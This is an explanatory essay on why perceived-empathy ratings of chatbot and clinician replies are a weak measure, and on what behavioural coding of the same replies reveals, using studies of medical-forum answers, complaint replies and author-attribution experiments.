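# Why perceived empathy ratings of AI responses are a weak measure, and what coded behaviour can add

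## What an empathy rating records and what behavioural coding records

An empathy rating is a score that a person gives a message for how empathic it seems, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science use these ratings to compare supportive messages written by people with those generated by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In behavioural coding, coders read the same messages and mark which actions each one contains and where, such as a question or a restatement of what the other person wrote. They follow a codebook, a set of written definitions with examples and rules for doubtful cases.

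Ratings are much more common than behavioural coding, and they have mostly favoured chatbots. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with health professionals. The chatbot's replies scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. The reviewers could pool figures from 13 of the 15 studies, all on ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The pooled gap was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. This is a large difference in how replies come across, but the ratings don't show what the chatbots wrote to produce it. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that few studies have examined this.

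### Four things called empathy

People use the word "empathy" for at least four things. It can mean a capacity, a person's general readiness to grasp and share what others feel. Psychologists usually measure this by asking people about themselves. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, for instance, has 28 statements such as "Other people's misfortunes do not usually disturb me a great deal". Empathy can also mean what a listener feels on hearing about a particular trouble. It can mean behaviour, which in a written exchange is just the words on the page. And it can mean the recipient's sense that somebody has understood.

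The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard connected the last three in a model set out in *The empathy cycle* (1981) and refined in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993). A listener resonates with what the other person is going through and conveys some of that, and the other person then takes it in. Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. A therapist may feel a great deal but hold back because the client is pressing on fearfully and an interruption would do harm, or the session may end first. The client may misunderstand a well-judged remark. Barrett-Lennard called this "slippage" and predicted that measures from different phases would correlate moderately at best. The correlations in the evidence he cited in 1993 were lower still, with judges' scores for what therapists expressed usually only weakly related to their clients' own scores, and sometimes unrelated.

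In a recent experiment, people's ratings of their own empathy also predicted their coded behaviour poorly. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people in the United States comfort an LLM that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. LLMs given separate prompts then scored the participants' messages on six behaviours. Self-reported trait empathy accounted for between 0.0% and 0.4% of the variation in those scores, and participants' views of their own performance did little better. After the conversations, 87% believed they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the LLM judge put only 9% at that level. Part of that gap may reflect a strict judge. But strictness alone would lower everyone's score and leave the order of participants mostly intact, and ranking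 participants by their self-ratings did not reproduce the judge's order.

With a chatbot, both the capacity for empathy and the feeling are in dispute. Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, distinguish inherent empathy, which a person or system actually has, from perceived empathy, which others observe in it. They point out that even between humans, we can only estimate inherent empathy through perceived empathy. Asking the system doesn't help. BlenderBot3, a 2022 chatbot, answered that of course it was empathetic, which is roughly what one would expect from its training data whether or not it was true. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, write that chatbots "display" empathy rather than "express" it, because to express something is to bring out what is inside. Barrett-Lennard's model is stricter than either paper.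 By his definition, a listener who mirrors back someone's words with a show of concern but feels nothing has not reached even the expressive phase.

Behavioural coding lets researchers compare responses without settling this dispute, because coders can identify a paraphrase in the same way whether a nurse or a language model produced it. The codes carry no information about the giver's inner state and should not be read as evidence of it.

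### Whose experience a rating reports

An empathy rating records the impression of the person who fills in the scale. The words of the reply influence that impression, but the rating doesn't record them, and it doesn't measure the giver's inner state either. When the rater is the recipient, the impression is close to the thing of interest, the experience of receiving the reply. In most comparisons of AI with clinicians, the rater is someone else. Howcroft and colleagues list this reliance on proxy raters, people who score a reply to another person's trouble, among the contested points in the literature.

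One widely used instrument, reproduced in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), asks raters how far they think a reply "would make the discloser feel understood". Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, told online participants to imagine that they were the patient who had posted the question. Both ratings are guesses about someone else's experience, or reports of an imagined one. They may be good guesses. Ruben and colleagues note that research on clinical communication has long used stand-in patients and has validated the practice. Concannon and Tomalin add a practical reason for using outside raters, which is that only the person who took part in a conversation can rate it from within, while any number of onlookers can score the transcript. But an onlooker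 doesn't know, for example, whether the patient has already heard the same advice from relatives.

There is a strong argument for empathy ratings when the recipient gives them. Barrett-Lennard, who expected the measures to disagree, held that in practice the effect of empathy depends on the recipient's perception, which should therefore be more closely related to any benefit than the feeling or the wording is. He also doubted that anyone could reduce empathy to a formula of actions. A parent who simply holds a distressed child may convey more than an accurate restatement would. If a man says that a reply left him feeling alone, a coder who found two validations in it can't correct him, because whether he was understood is partly his to judge. This argument gives much less support to a crowd worker's score for a stranger's forum post, which is the kind of rating used in most of the comparisons.

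### The instruments

The simplest instrument is a single question. For *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people read replies to nine scenarios, such as breaking the news of a serious illness, and scored each reply from 1, "not at all compassionate", to 5, "very compassionate". ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude, whose replies were produced in January 2024, each averaged 4.1, while health professionals averaged 2.6. A single question is quick and everyone can answer it, but a researcher can't tell from the score whether a 4 was for warmth or for practical help.

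Multi-item scales divide the judgement into several ratings. The best known in medicine is the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure, or CARE, in which patients rate ten aspects of a consultation from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total between 10 and 50. The ten aspects, listed in *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia*, include putting the patient at ease, letting the patient tell their "story", explaining things well and helping the patient take control. CARE was designed for consultations with a doctor. Concannon and Tomalin observe that patients rate whether the doctor was really listening and not looking at the notes or the computer, which makes no sense for a chatbot. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of AI tools for doctors, included studies that used CARE and studies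 that used single items, and converted the scores to standard deviations to compare them. The converted scores share a unit, but some still come from ten questions about a consultation and others from a single question about a text.

Some instruments combine rating and coding by having readers score named behaviours. One is EPITOME, a 2020 framework that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way to make expressed empathy measurable in text. Readers grade a reply on three mechanisms: emotional reactions (warmth or concern), interpretations (conveying an understanding of the person's experience) and explorations (asking to learn more).

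Full behavioural coding labels a reply phrase by phrase instead of grading it. Gueorguieva and colleagues use a codebook of ten tactics, each an identifiable move in a supportive message, and their coders link every tactic to the words that express it. Researchers can use these labels to produce three kinds of record. A presence code records whether a tactic occurs in a reply. A count records how often it occurs, with a rule for what makes one occurrence; in this codebook, three pieces of advice in a row count as one. A sequence records the order of the tactics, with a letter for each, so that researchers can look for patterns that recur across hundreds of replies.

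### Two replies to the same person

In an invented example, a woman writes that she is caring for her sick father and has hardly slept for weeks. One reply reads, "I'm so sorry. You're looking after your dad day and night with almost no rest. That would exhaust anyone. Try to take one evening a week for yourself." Another reads, "I nursed my mother through her last winter. What are the nights like for you? I can drive you both to the hospital on Thursday."

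In Gueorguieva and colleagues' scheme, the first reply opens with an emotional expression (X), then paraphrases (P), validates (V) and advises (A). The second consists of a self-disclosure, a question and an offer of assistance, but a rater could well give both replies a 4 for empathy.

| Record | "I'm so sorry..." | "I nursed my mother..." |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy rating (1 to 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Tactics present | Emotional expression, paraphrasing, validation, advice | Self-disclosure, questioning, assistance |
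| Number of tactics | 4 | 3 |
| Sequence | X, P, V, A | Self-disclosure, questioning, assistance |

The replies share no tactic but get the same rating. That is fine for some purposes, since two different messages can comfort equally well. But if a developer changed a model so that it wrote the first kind of reply to everyone, its average rating could stay at 4 even though it no longer asked questions or offered help.

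The codes also miss some things, such as whether the woman wanted advice and whether a statement is true. Whether it is true can depend on who wrote it, because a neighbour can give someone a lift and a chatbot can't. Concannon and Tomalin use the term "credibility fallacy" for statements about a system's own experience that the reader knows to be impossible, as when a chatbot recommends chamomile tea because, it says, the tea helps when it can't sleep. A coder would mark self-disclosure in that sentence just as in the neighbour's.

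Codebooks also differ on which behaviours count as empathic. Gueorguieva and colleagues list advice and self-disclosure among empathic tactics. In the 2026 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, unsolicited advice and turning the conversation to oneself both lower the score. So the suggestion about a free evening is an empathic tactic under the first scheme and, if the woman had not asked for advice, a fault under the second. Neither team is mistaken, because Gueorguieva and colleagues set out to describe what supportive writers do, while Kumar and colleagues built a score from theories of what supporters ought to do. A total of "empathic behaviours" depends on which approach the codebook takes, so readers need to know which one was used.

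### Agreement between coders

Coding is only worth the trouble if two people with the same codebook mark the same things. This is inter-rater reliability, and raw agreement is a poor guide to it. Suppose two coders go through 100 sentences and decide for each whether it validates the recipient's feelings. They agree on 80. If each of them marks half of the sentences, however, two coders working at random would both answer yes on about 25 and both answer no on another 25, so luck alone would give 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

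kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when a behaviour is rare. If two coders each find validation in 10 of 100 sentences, but never in the same sentence, they still agree on 80% of the sentences because neither marked them. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Krippendorff's alpha, the other common statistic, also corrects for chance and can handle more than two coders and missing marks.

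Good agreement between coders depends heavily on rules for separating similar tactics. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' codebook, "You're not alone" counts as validation unless the writer goes on to share a similar experience, in which case it counts as self-disclosure. Without that rule, two careful coders could label the phrase differently every time. Coders can also agree on which tactics occur but not on their order, so the team checked order separately by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one coder's sequence into another's.

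Two recipients who disagree about whether a reply was empathic may both be right, whereas disagreement between coders means that someone has misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear, and they can usually settle it by talking. Researchers normally average recipients' ratings, and the average is steady with enough raters. But an average of 4 may come from people who all felt fairly well understood, or from a group in which most were delighted and a few felt brushed off.

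### Validity and the halo effect

A measure can be perfectly reliable but have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a score captures what it is meant to measure. Concannon and Tomalin give the clear example of XiaoIce, a Microsoft social chatbot whose developers judged its empathy by the number of turns in a conversation and the number of active users. Both figures are easy to count accurately, but they don't show empathy, since people may also play a computer game all day without anyone concluding that the game is empathetic.

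Ratings of individual replies have subtler versions of the problem. *Empathy AI in healthcare* asked participants how compassionate the replies were but reported that they found the chatbots "more empathetic", although it treats compassion and empathy as different concepts. Length is a bigger worry. Longer replies typically scored higher in the same study, and *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2024 review that warned of longer responses getting higher empathy scores whatever their content. Readers may take length as a sign of effort, which is arguably part of caring, but if padding a reply raises its score, the score partly measures padding.

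Discriminant validity is the extent to which scores for different qualities differ when the qualities themselves differ. Kumar and colleagues tested this in 2025 on annotations by communication experts. The instrument with the "discloser" wording has nine questions, including whether the recipient would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For each question the team computed a variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the question's variation that the other questions predict. Eight of the nine factors were above 10, which means that the other answers predicted more than 90% of the variation in each of those eight questions. In another framework, with one question each for empathy, relevance and fluency, all three factors were above 10, so the empathy rating added very little information to the ratings of relevance and fluency.

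CARE raises the same doubt. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* says its developers suggest that items 1 to 6 mainly concern the affective side of empathy and the others its cognitive and behavioural sides. The study also reports CARE's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items move together, as 0.93. A high alpha is in one sense a mark of quality, but alpha also rises with the number of items (ten items with an average correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81), and it can't show what the items have in common. *Perceived Relational Empathy and Resilience in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 74.82% of the variance in the Italian version, so the ten questions may be recording one overall opinion of the doctor.

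The likely mechanism is the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the answer to every specific question. Ruben and colleagues asked participants to rate empathy, quality of information, trust, liking and how good the response was. All five scores were higher for the chatbot's text, and higher when participants believed that a physician had written it. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would replies that were better in every respect, and the ratings alone can't separate the two explanations. The effect of the believed author is harder to attribute to the replies, because changing the name on a message doesn't change the information in it, yet the score for quality of information still rose when participants believed the author was a physician.

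Coders are also open to halo effects, and how much depends on what they are asked to code. Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code 13 elements, including whether a reply gave the impression of being hurried, which is close to a rating. A coder's general liking for a reply is far less likely to affect whether they record that it contains a question. In their 2025 comparison of frameworks, Kumar and colleagues found that experts generally agreed more on behaviours with clear markers in the text, such as questions and advice, than on items that required guessing a speaker's intentions or a listener's state of mind.

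## Doctors and ChatGPT on a medical forum: the same answers rated, then coded

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review. It appeared in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where members of the public ask medical questions and volunteers answer. All the questions dated from October 2022, and each had a reply from a physician whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked. In December 2022 the researchers pasted each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply.

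Five licensed health professionals, all of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the replies, with three raters for each question. They saw the question and both replies in random order, with authors' names and giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They chose the better reply, then scored each one for "the quality of information provided" and "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The empathy score, from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic), is the study's only evidence on empathy.

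Raters gave ChatGPT's replies an average empathy score of 3.65 and the physicians' replies 2.15. They also preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Of ChatGPT's replies, 45.1% scored 4 ("empathetic") or higher, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. This almost tenfold difference is mainly due to the physicians' low scores. More than half of ChatGPT's replies also scored below 4.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician addressed the fear in the first sentence, "Sounds like you will be fine", then advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, described how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that would call for a doctor and said in the last paragraph that blindness was unlikely. The empathy scores were 2.33 for the physician and 4.67 for ChatGPT.

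The two replies also differed greatly in length, which was typical. Physicians wrote 52 words on average and ChatGPT 211. Three-quarters of the physicians' replies had 62 words or fewer, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's had at least 168. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that their raters might have mistaken length for empathy. They also noted that nobody had validated the empathy question, that raters who were co-authors could be biased, and that patients might have judged the replies differently.

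### How far the finding spread

Later studies mostly agreed with the first. Howcroft and colleagues translated their pooled gap of 0.87 standard deviations into a 73% chance that a ChatGPT reply would seem more empathic than a human one. The 73% follows from the 0.87 if the ratings of each group form a bell curve with the same spread. A random AI rating minus a random human rating then averages 0.87, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 because both ratings vary. The AI reply scores higher when this difference is above zero, which is 0.87 / 1.41 = 0.615 standard deviations below the average. About 73% of a bell curve lies above that point. The human reply would score higher in the other 27% of pairs, although many pairs would tie on a real five-point scale.

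The individual effects behind that average ranged from −0.99, in a dermatology study where the doctors scored higher, to 2.08, for replies to complaints at a Singapore hospital. The reviewers' I², the estimated share of variation between studies beyond sampling error, was 97%. The forum study had one of the largest effects, 1.91, partly because its standard deviation is for scores averaged over three raters. Averaging smooths out some of the disagreement between raters, which makes the standard deviation smaller and the standardised gap larger.

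The setting seems to matter a good deal. Only two of the 15 studies had clinicians answer their own patients with access to their records. These were the dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues and a study by Small and colleagues, which found an effect of 0.48 in favour of GPT-4. Both effects are below the pooled average. Two studies can't settle the matter, but a volunteer answering a stranger is probably easy to outscore on empathy. Howcroft and colleagues make a similar point about tone on public forums, where the people who ask are often desperate and have trouble getting timely care.

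They also warn that none of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions being answered, and that 14 of the studies used unvalidated measures. The exception, by Maida and colleagues, had stand-in patients rate ChatGPT and neurologists on the CARE scale. Its effect of 0.15 was the smallest of those that favoured the chatbot. This may be a coincidence, particularly as CARE was designed for consultations, but it gives no reason to expect a bigger gap with better measures.

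The choice of rater can change the result too. Xu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with rheumatologists on questions about lupus, using a scale from 0 to 10. For the Chinese replies, rheumatologist raters put ChatGPT ahead by 0.48, while patients with lupus put it ahead by only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. For the English replies, the gap was 1.32 among patients and 0.13 among rheumatologist raters.

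One study in the review counted behaviour instead of collecting ratings. Li and colleagues coded statements of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chats with dermatologists and with Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. In contrast to the ratings, which favoured AI, the dermatologists used more of this language overall, although the model used more statements of compassion. The study is weak evidence that coding favours humans, because nobody had prompted the model to be empathic and the review found no mention of blinding.

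As in the pooled medical result, people in studies outside medicine tended to rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. According to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column, it covers 23 studies, in which researchers usually collected human and AI replies to a described situation and had a separate group of people rate them. Its companion, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* (Gueorguieva and colleagues), pools 19 effects. All 19 favoured AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54. Hedges' g is a standardised difference corrected for small samples, and by the calculation above, 0.54 gives the AI reply a 65% chance of the higher rating.

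Ong and colleagues contrast this advantage with the finding that people rate a text as less empathic when they believe AI wrote it. They also describe a paradox: people tend to choose human empathy over AI empathy, even if they sometimes rate the AI's higher or would have to wait for the human's. Most of the research is short-term, and few studies have looked at whether culture or loneliness changes the result.

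Newer models have not reversed the pattern on medical forums. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians. The physicians' replies drew more negative ratings on nine of ten qualities, including empathy. The pattern did not hold in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, where 30 health professionals rated AI texts and physicians' texts about equally for empathy. An estimated 42.1% of scores for the AI texts and 43.0% for the physicians' texts were 4 or higher, compared with 85.2% for AI drafts that a physician had revised.

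*Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2023 empathy question to compare eight chatbots on 48 questions. Psychiatrists gave 54.2% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's replies a score of 4 or more, whereas volunteers with no medical training, who read the same replies as potential users, did so for 27.1%. The psychiatrists ranked Gemini first and the volunteers ranked DeepSeek-V3 first, though its lead among the volunteers was only two replies out of 48. The raters in the 2023 study were all clinicians, and these figures suggest that clinicians may rate chatbots' empathy more generously than potential users do.

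### The same replies with true and false authors

Ruben and colleagues reused the 2023 replies to study how much the believed author affects ratings and what the replies contain. They picked 65 of the 195 questions at random and kept both replies to each. Participants in the United States each read one question and one reply as if they were the patient, then gave five ratings from 1 to 5. Some read ChatGPT's reply and others the physician's. Whichever reply participants read, the researchers told some that a chatbot had written it and others that a physician had. This 2 × 2 design separates the effect of the text from the effect of the stated author.

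| Average empathy rating | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician's reply | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's text scored about one point higher than the physician's under either name (0.97 and 1.07). Attributing a text to the physician added 0.35 points to ChatGPT's text and 0.25 to the physician's, a difference that was not significant. The text therefore mattered roughly three to four times as much as the name. Even when participants knew who had written each reply, ChatGPT's scored higher (3.30 against 2.58). Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, also found that replies attributed to humans scored higher.

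The effect of the name is less secure than the effect of the text. The team recruited 2,484 people and analysed the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and correctly recalled who had supposedly written the reply. Of these, 978 had been told "physician" and 476 "chatbot". If equal numbers were assigned to each name, the checks removed about a fifth of the first group and more than three-fifths of the second. People who readily accept that a chatbot wrote a medical answer may differ from people who don't, in which case differences between the columns could reflect the readers as well as the name. Comparing the rows avoids this problem, because similar numbers of people within each column read each text.

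A gap of about one point is still smaller than the 1.5 points of 2023, even though the replies came from the same set. Part of the reason may be that the clinicians in 2023 saw both replies together and had to choose the better one before scoring them. A two-line answer looks curt beside a full page but may seem merely short when read alone. The two groups of raters also differed, so the study design may not explain the whole difference.

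ChatGPT's lead was almost as large on the other ratings. Under the chatbot's name, it was 0.84 points for quality of information, 0.82 for trust and 0.85 for liking. Under the physician's name, it was 0.97, 0.82 and 1.07. In the clinicians' 2023 ratings, replies that scored higher for quality also tended to score higher for empathy, with a correlation of 0.59 for the physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's.

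### What the coders found

Eleven trained research assistants coded the 130 replies without knowing who had written them, and their training never mentioned AI. Five or six of them coded each reply, scoring each of 13 elements on a three-point scale from "not present" to "very present" based on how often and how strongly it occurred. The researchers averaged the coders' scores and compared the two replies to each question.

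| Element | ChatGPT | Physicians | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgemental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
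| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

The last column gives the average difference between paired replies divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It isn't on the same scale as the review's 0.87, which uses the standard deviation of the ratings themselves.

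Validation comes eighth in this table, although many people would name it first if asked what an empathic reply contains. ChatGPT's lead was much larger for seeming unhurried, attending to the particular case, encouraging follow-up and presenting the answer in an orderly way. It also gave more biomedical information without using more jargon. Much of this would be welcome in a patient leaflet. Readers who rate such a reply highly for empathy may be responding to its thoroughness at least as much as to its warmth.

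The largest difference is on seeming hurried, which is more an impression than a behaviour, and a 17-word reply will probably seem rushed however much its writer cared. "Active listening" and "non-judgemental language" call for similar judgements. Hiding the author's name keeps out prejudice about doctors and chatbots, but the coders could still see how long each reply was. Validation and praise are easier to point to in a text, and the differences on them were about half as large or smaller. The coders still scored these by their impression of how often and how strongly they appeared, so a high score for validation could mean one emphatic sentence or several mild ones.

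The researchers also excluded replies that asked for further information, because such a reply implies that the conversation will continue. This makes sense for an experiment in which each participant reads one reply, and it can't have changed the averages much, since such replies had occurred only 12 times in the original 195. But asking a question is one of the main ways to find out what someone is going through, and none of the 13 elements covers it.

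### Why the codes explained the doctors' ratings better

Ruben and colleagues then tested whether the coded elements predicted the participants' empathy ratings. They first used principal components analysis to combine elements that tended to rise and fall together, which gave three components for the physicians' replies and four for ChatGPT's. The first component in each set was "relationship-oriented", with validation, reassurance, active listening and similar elements, and it predicted higher ratings in both cases. Together, the components accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings of the physicians' replies, but only 22% for ChatGPT's.

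With 65 replies on each side, these shares are imprecise, with standard errors of about 7 and 8 percentage points by the usual approximation. But a 40-point gap is too wide to be due to chance.

Restricted range is an obvious possible explanation. If every reply is equally unhurried, being unhurried can't explain why some replies score higher than others, even if readers value it highly. ChatGPT's scores did vary less than the physicians' for seeming hurried (a standard deviation of 0.31 against 0.60) and for encouraging follow-up (0.42 against 0.65). But they varied more for validation (0.81 against 0.45), reassurance (0.61 against 0.50) and emotional information (0.60 against 0.40), which all belong to the component that predicted ratings for both ChatGPT and the physicians. The empathy ratings varied by almost the same amount for ChatGPT's replies (0.80) as for the physicians' (0.76).

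A rough calculation gives an upper limit for this explanation. Suppose that readers respond to the coded elements in the same way whoever wrote the reply, and that every element varied as little in ChatGPT's replies, relative to the physicians', as seeming hurried did. The ratio of the standard deviations is 0.31 / 0.60 = 0.517. Variance goes with the square of that, 0.267, so the explained part would shrink from 0.62 to 0.62 × 0.267 = 0.166, while the unexplained part stayed at 0.38. The expected share is then

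0.166 / (0.166 + 0.38) = 0.30

or 30%, which is still above the 22% observed, on an assumption that greatly overstates the restriction. The overall spread of ChatGPT's ratings should also have narrowed by about a quarter, and it didn't. In absolute terms, the variance that the codes left unexplained was 0.38 × 0.76² = 0.22 for the physicians and 0.78 × 0.80² = 0.50 for ChatGPT. Restricted range may contribute something, but ratings of ChatGPT's replies also varied for reasons that the codes did not capture.

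Some of that variation may be noise. The team's direct comparison of the two sets gives average ratings of 3.25 and 2.60, close to those from participants who had been told the true author, so the regressions may have used only those participants. If so, each ChatGPT reply had about four raters and each physician's reply about eight, and an average over four people is considerably less stable than one over eight.

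Effort is another likely reason. The physicians' replies ranged from a single hurried line to several careful paragraphs, and a doctor who took the time probably listened, reassured and explained in the same reply. A physician's score on almost any element would then also indicate how much effort the physician had made, which readers reward. ChatGPT writes a full reply to everyone, so its scores don't indicate effort in this way. The components fit this explanation, since seeming unhurried belonged to the relationship-oriented component for the physicians but to a separate one for ChatGPT.

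The codes may also miss how well a reply fits the person. A 28-year-old man, whose cardiologist was checking him for a narrowing of the aorta, had read that people who went untreated in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician told him, "YOU are not a statistic", and explained that the figure was for people who never get treatment. ChatGPT called his anxiety understandable, defined the condition and recommended a thorough evaluation by a cardiologist, which he was already having. Both replies contain concern and information, and ChatGPT's clearly encourages follow-up, but only the physician's explains why the number that frightened him didn't apply. None of the 13 elements covers whether a reply addresses the person's specific fear.

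### Is it only length?

ChatGPT's replies in the forum study were four times as long as the physicians', so length could in principle account for the whole result. When Ayers and colleagues kept only physicians' replies above the median length, the preference for ChatGPT dropped from 78.6% to 71.4%, and among the longest quarter it dropped to 62.0%. ChatGPT also stayed ahead on empathy. But the cutoff for the longest quarter was 62 words, far shorter than a typical ChatGPT reply, so even this comparison didn't match the two sides for length. The drop in preference suggests that length, or the effort behind it, accounts for some of the gap.

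The Singapore complaint study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2024), looked more closely at length. It compared GPT-4's replies to 19 complaints that patients had emailed to a hospital with the replies staff had sent. The 188 raters, most of them health care workers, did not know who had written each reply. GPT-4's replies averaged 238 words and had a median empathy score of 8 out of 10, while the staff's averaged 76 words and had a median score of 4. Across all the replies, each extra word was associated with a rise of 0.015 to 0.019 points, depending on the question, with the largest rise for empathy. At that rate, the 162-word difference in length would correspond to about 3.1 points, or three-quarters of the gap in empathy scores.

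That calculation is misleading because nearly all the long replies were ChatGPT's, so a slope fitted to both groups mixes the effect of length with the effect of the author. When the researchers separated the two groups, longer replies scored higher only among those written by staff. They suggest that a reply needs a certain minimum length, beyond which extra words add little. This is plausible, but ChatGPT's replies were a weak test of it because the prompt limited them to 250 words, or 350 for complex cases, which left little room for their length to vary. The researchers also compared one 195-word staff reply with six ChatGPT replies of 181 to 212 words. ChatGPT's replies still scored higher on every question, though a single staff reply is weak evidence.

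*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* found the same asymmetry for satisfaction. Clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. Longer clinician replies were associated with higher satisfaction, but the AI's showed no significant association. *SENSE-7* (2025) is a better test of the effect of length on ratings of chatbot replies, because its replies varied more in length. Across 695 live conversations, the models' average replies ranged from about 650 to 1,830 characters, and length had no significant effect on empathy ratings for either single turns or whole conversations.

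Shortening a chatbot's replies may still lower its empathy ratings. Howcroft and colleagues' review includes a study by Soroudi and colleagues of replies to questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than those of surgeons and other clinicians, but its brief replies did not. The sample was small, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that raters found the brief replies and the clinicians' replies equally empathetic.

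The clearest evidence against a pure length effect comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, whose human writers wrote long answers. In their study, freelancers with a background in psychology and three models answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support.

| Writer | Average words | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 234 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |
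| Qwen 2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |

GPT-4 Turbo's replies were the same average length as the freelancers' and scored about half a point higher. Llama's and Qwen's replies were much shorter than the freelancers' but scored about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's. If length alone produced high ratings, the freelancers should have scored higher than Llama and Qwen.

The gap was much smaller than in the forum study, though, at 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations compared with 1.91. The topics, raters and models all differed, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to length. But these writers were paid and trained and had no word limit, whereas most of the forum's doctors had written a few lines to a stranger in their own time. Much of the original gap probably came from how little those doctors wrote, and the rest from how ChatGPT wrote.

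## The same message credited to a person or to an AI

In the experiment with replies from the medical forum, crediting a text to a physician raised its empathy rating by about a third of a point, but the participants were only imagining that they were the patient. Rubin and colleagues (a different team from the Ruben group, which ran the forum experiment) studied how crediting a reply to a person or an AI affects people when the reply is about something from their own lives. In their nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI models wrote the replies, and the researchers told some participants that a person had written them.

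### One source of replies, two stated authors

Zhao (2025) describes and repeats the first of these studies in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. The researchers told each of the 725 participants that they were paired with either an AI or another participant. Everyone wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, supposedly while the AI generated a reply or the other person typed one. In both groups, GPT-4 wrote the reply, following instructions to respond to the particular experience and convey understanding, shared feeling and care. Participants rated how empathic the reply was overall and on each of those three aspects. They also rated "positivity resonance", the average of three questions about mutual warmth, a mutual sense of being energised, and mutual trust.

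Each participant got a reply to their own story, so no two people read exactly the same words. But because participants were assigned at random, with hundreds in each group, the replies in the two groups should be equally good on average. A clear gap in the ratings then has to come from the stated author.

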